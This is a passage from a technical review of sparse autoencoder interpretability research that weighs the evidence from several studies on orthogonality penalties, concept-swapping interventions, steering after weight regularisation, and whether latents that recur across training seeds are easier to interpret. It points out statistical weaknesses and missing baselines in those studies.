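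The penalties make little difference on sparse probing and RAVEL. OrtSAE matched BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on both, and C2R matched BatchTopK on RAVEL. This is consistent with the SCR results. A classifier can recognise sentiment from a latent that misses some cases, particularly if it can use several latents, and its accuracy does not fall if other latents repeat the information. SCR and TPP are more demanding because the information must also be absent from the latents that remain after the selected ones are ablated.

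### Swapping one concept for another

The most direct evidence that orthogonality helps with interventions comes from Miller and colleagues, who replaced first names inside Gemma-2-2B. They found twelve latents for male names, such as Mike and Jacob, and chose 30 school mathematics problems about men. In each problem, they switched off the original name's latent wherever it fired and activated the latent for one of the other eleven names at a fixed strength. This gave $12 \times 11 \times 30 = 3{,}960$ attempts for each SAE.

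With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 62.2 per cent without the penalty. The rate rose with each increase in penalty strength. All the models almost always dropped the old name, and their arithmetic accuracy did not change significantly. In one demonstration, the experimenters replaced the latent for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages a year.

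Miller and colleagues also measured side effects, in two ways. One is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order in the altered answer, where a higher value means less disturbance. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the latents used in the two answers, where a lower value is better:

| Penalty weight | Shared text, names | Divergence, names | Shared text, animals | Divergence, animals | Shared text, places | Divergence, places |
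|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

The strictest penalty slightly reduced the disturbance for names, but the weaker ones increased it. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that less overlap always means less interference. For animals, all three penalties preserved more of the text. For places, only the strictest penalty lowered the divergence, and none preserved more text. According to the paper's discussion, the strictest penalty led to significantly more shared text on the place problems, but the paper's tables show that gain for animals.

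An experiment on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, using an SAE with 14,336 latents, supports the main result. Stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest were also better at removing the old name. Arithmetic accuracy looked somewhat lower under them, but the intervals were too wide to confirm a drop.

The study's design limits these results in three ways. The language model had adapted to each SAE, so researchers studying an existing network might not see the same improvement. The confidence intervals cover variation between attempts that share twelve latents and thirty problems, but not variation between training runs. Finally, as the paper acknowledges, a person's name doesn't affect the answer to a sum. Replacing a quantity or an operation would be a more demanding test of isolated control, because the answer should change predictably.

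The paper also does not test the proposed mechanism on the twelve name latents, because it reports overlap only for random samples of the dictionary. Two name latents interfere if their directions overlap, so if the mechanism is right, the cosines among the twelve should be lower in the penalised SAEs, and the pairs that separated most should improve the most.

### Steering after weight regularisation

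Jedryszek and Crook tested steering on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M at $K = 40$. They drew 300 live latents from an ordinary SAE and 300 from one trained with an L2 penalty on its weights. They had a language model describe each latent, then steered the network with it on three prompts. GPT-5.1 scored from 1 to 5 how closely the steered text related to the described concept compared with unsteered text. A score of 3 meant no difference, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

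Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3 per cent) with the ordinary SAE and in 72 of 555 (13.0 per cent) with the regularised one. The regularised SAE had fewer attempts because only 185 of its 300 latents received a valid description, whereas all 300 ordinary latents did. Jedryszek and Crook disclose this restriction and regard the other 115 latents as weakly structured.

A latent that nobody can describe is not much use to someone choosing latents to steer with. If the attempts with those 115 latents count as failures, the success rate is 72 of 900, or 8.0 per cent, which is not significantly different from 6.3 per cent in a simple test that treats every attempt as independent ($p \approx 0.17$). The penalty also removed about 90 per cent of the latents. If the samples are representative, the ordinary dictionary contains the equivalent of about 1,040 latents that steer successfully,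 and the regularised one about 140, although many of the 1,040 could be near-copies.

The study has no baseline for chance. The network sampled its text at random, so two passages would differ even without steering, and the judge would sometimes rate one as closer to the concept. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how many of the 6.3 per cent are real successes.

The same selection affects the autointerp result. Among latents with valid descriptions, the distribution of scores was almost the same with and without the penalty, but this comparison leaves out the 38 per cent of regularised latents that were hardest to describe.

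Jedryszek and Crook suggest that regularisation makes a latent's description match its effect more closely, because the rank correlation between autointerp score and steering success rose from 0.060 to 0.144. The change may be real, since the slope relating the two also rose significantly. But a correlation of 0.144 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in ranks, so even in the regularised SAE, a good description barely helps predict which latents will steer successfully.

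The penalty's results on *SAEBench* are harder to assess. Regularised SAEs were often among those that no other SAE beat on every measure at once. But five of the six penalty strengths in the search were above zero, one of them as low as $10^{-12}$, so regularised SAEs would make up most of that group even if the penalty had no effect.

### Does agreement between seeds make a latent interpretable?

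*Position* reports that matched latents from different runs have more similar written explanations when the latents themselves are more similar. This is reassuring, because an explanation method that described the same direction differently each time would be useless. It does not show that consistent latents have more accurate explanations. Two identical latents that respond to an incoherent mixture of texts would also receive similar explanations, and both would predict the latents' activations badly.

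Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart in another run were still interpretable. If several sets of directions can represent the same activations, as Gerasimov and colleagues' shared subspaces suggest, each run may find interpretable latents that no other run finds. Conversely, weight regularisation made the live latents more consistent across seeds, but those with valid descriptions scored no better than before, and many more had no valid description.

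Brzozowski and Chung relate both reproducibility and interpretability to the dot product of a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. The dot product had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a larger SAE reproduced the latent, but only 0.32 with the autointerp score, or about 10 per cent of the variance. These two correlations are not enough to determine how reproducibility relates to interpretability. Even if both were measured on the same latents, the correlation between reproducibility and interpretability could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.93.

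Aligned training sets this dot product to 1 for every latent, so it no longer indicates quality. Evaluating the method requires a measure that its training does not target, just as evaluating an orthogonality penalty requires a measure other than mean cosine.

Brzozowski and Chung used SCR to compare aligned and ordinary SAEs with about 65,000 latents. On Pythia-160M, aligned SAEs scored higher at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SAEs were slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, above which aligned SAEs led by a growing margin. The paper attributes this to the SAE having to be more selective about which latents it activates, but an SAE with a higher L0 is less selective. The benefit on Gemma is largest at high L0, where a person would have to read the most latents to understand an input.

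Firing frequency complicates any comparison of consistent and inconsistent latents. Latents that fire often match better between seeds, and they may also be easier or harder to describe for reasons unrelated to consistency. Comparing autointerp scores within one SAE for consistent and inconsistent latents that fire equally often would separate the two effects. Repeating the comparison on an untrained network would show how much of the remaining difference depends on what the network has learned.
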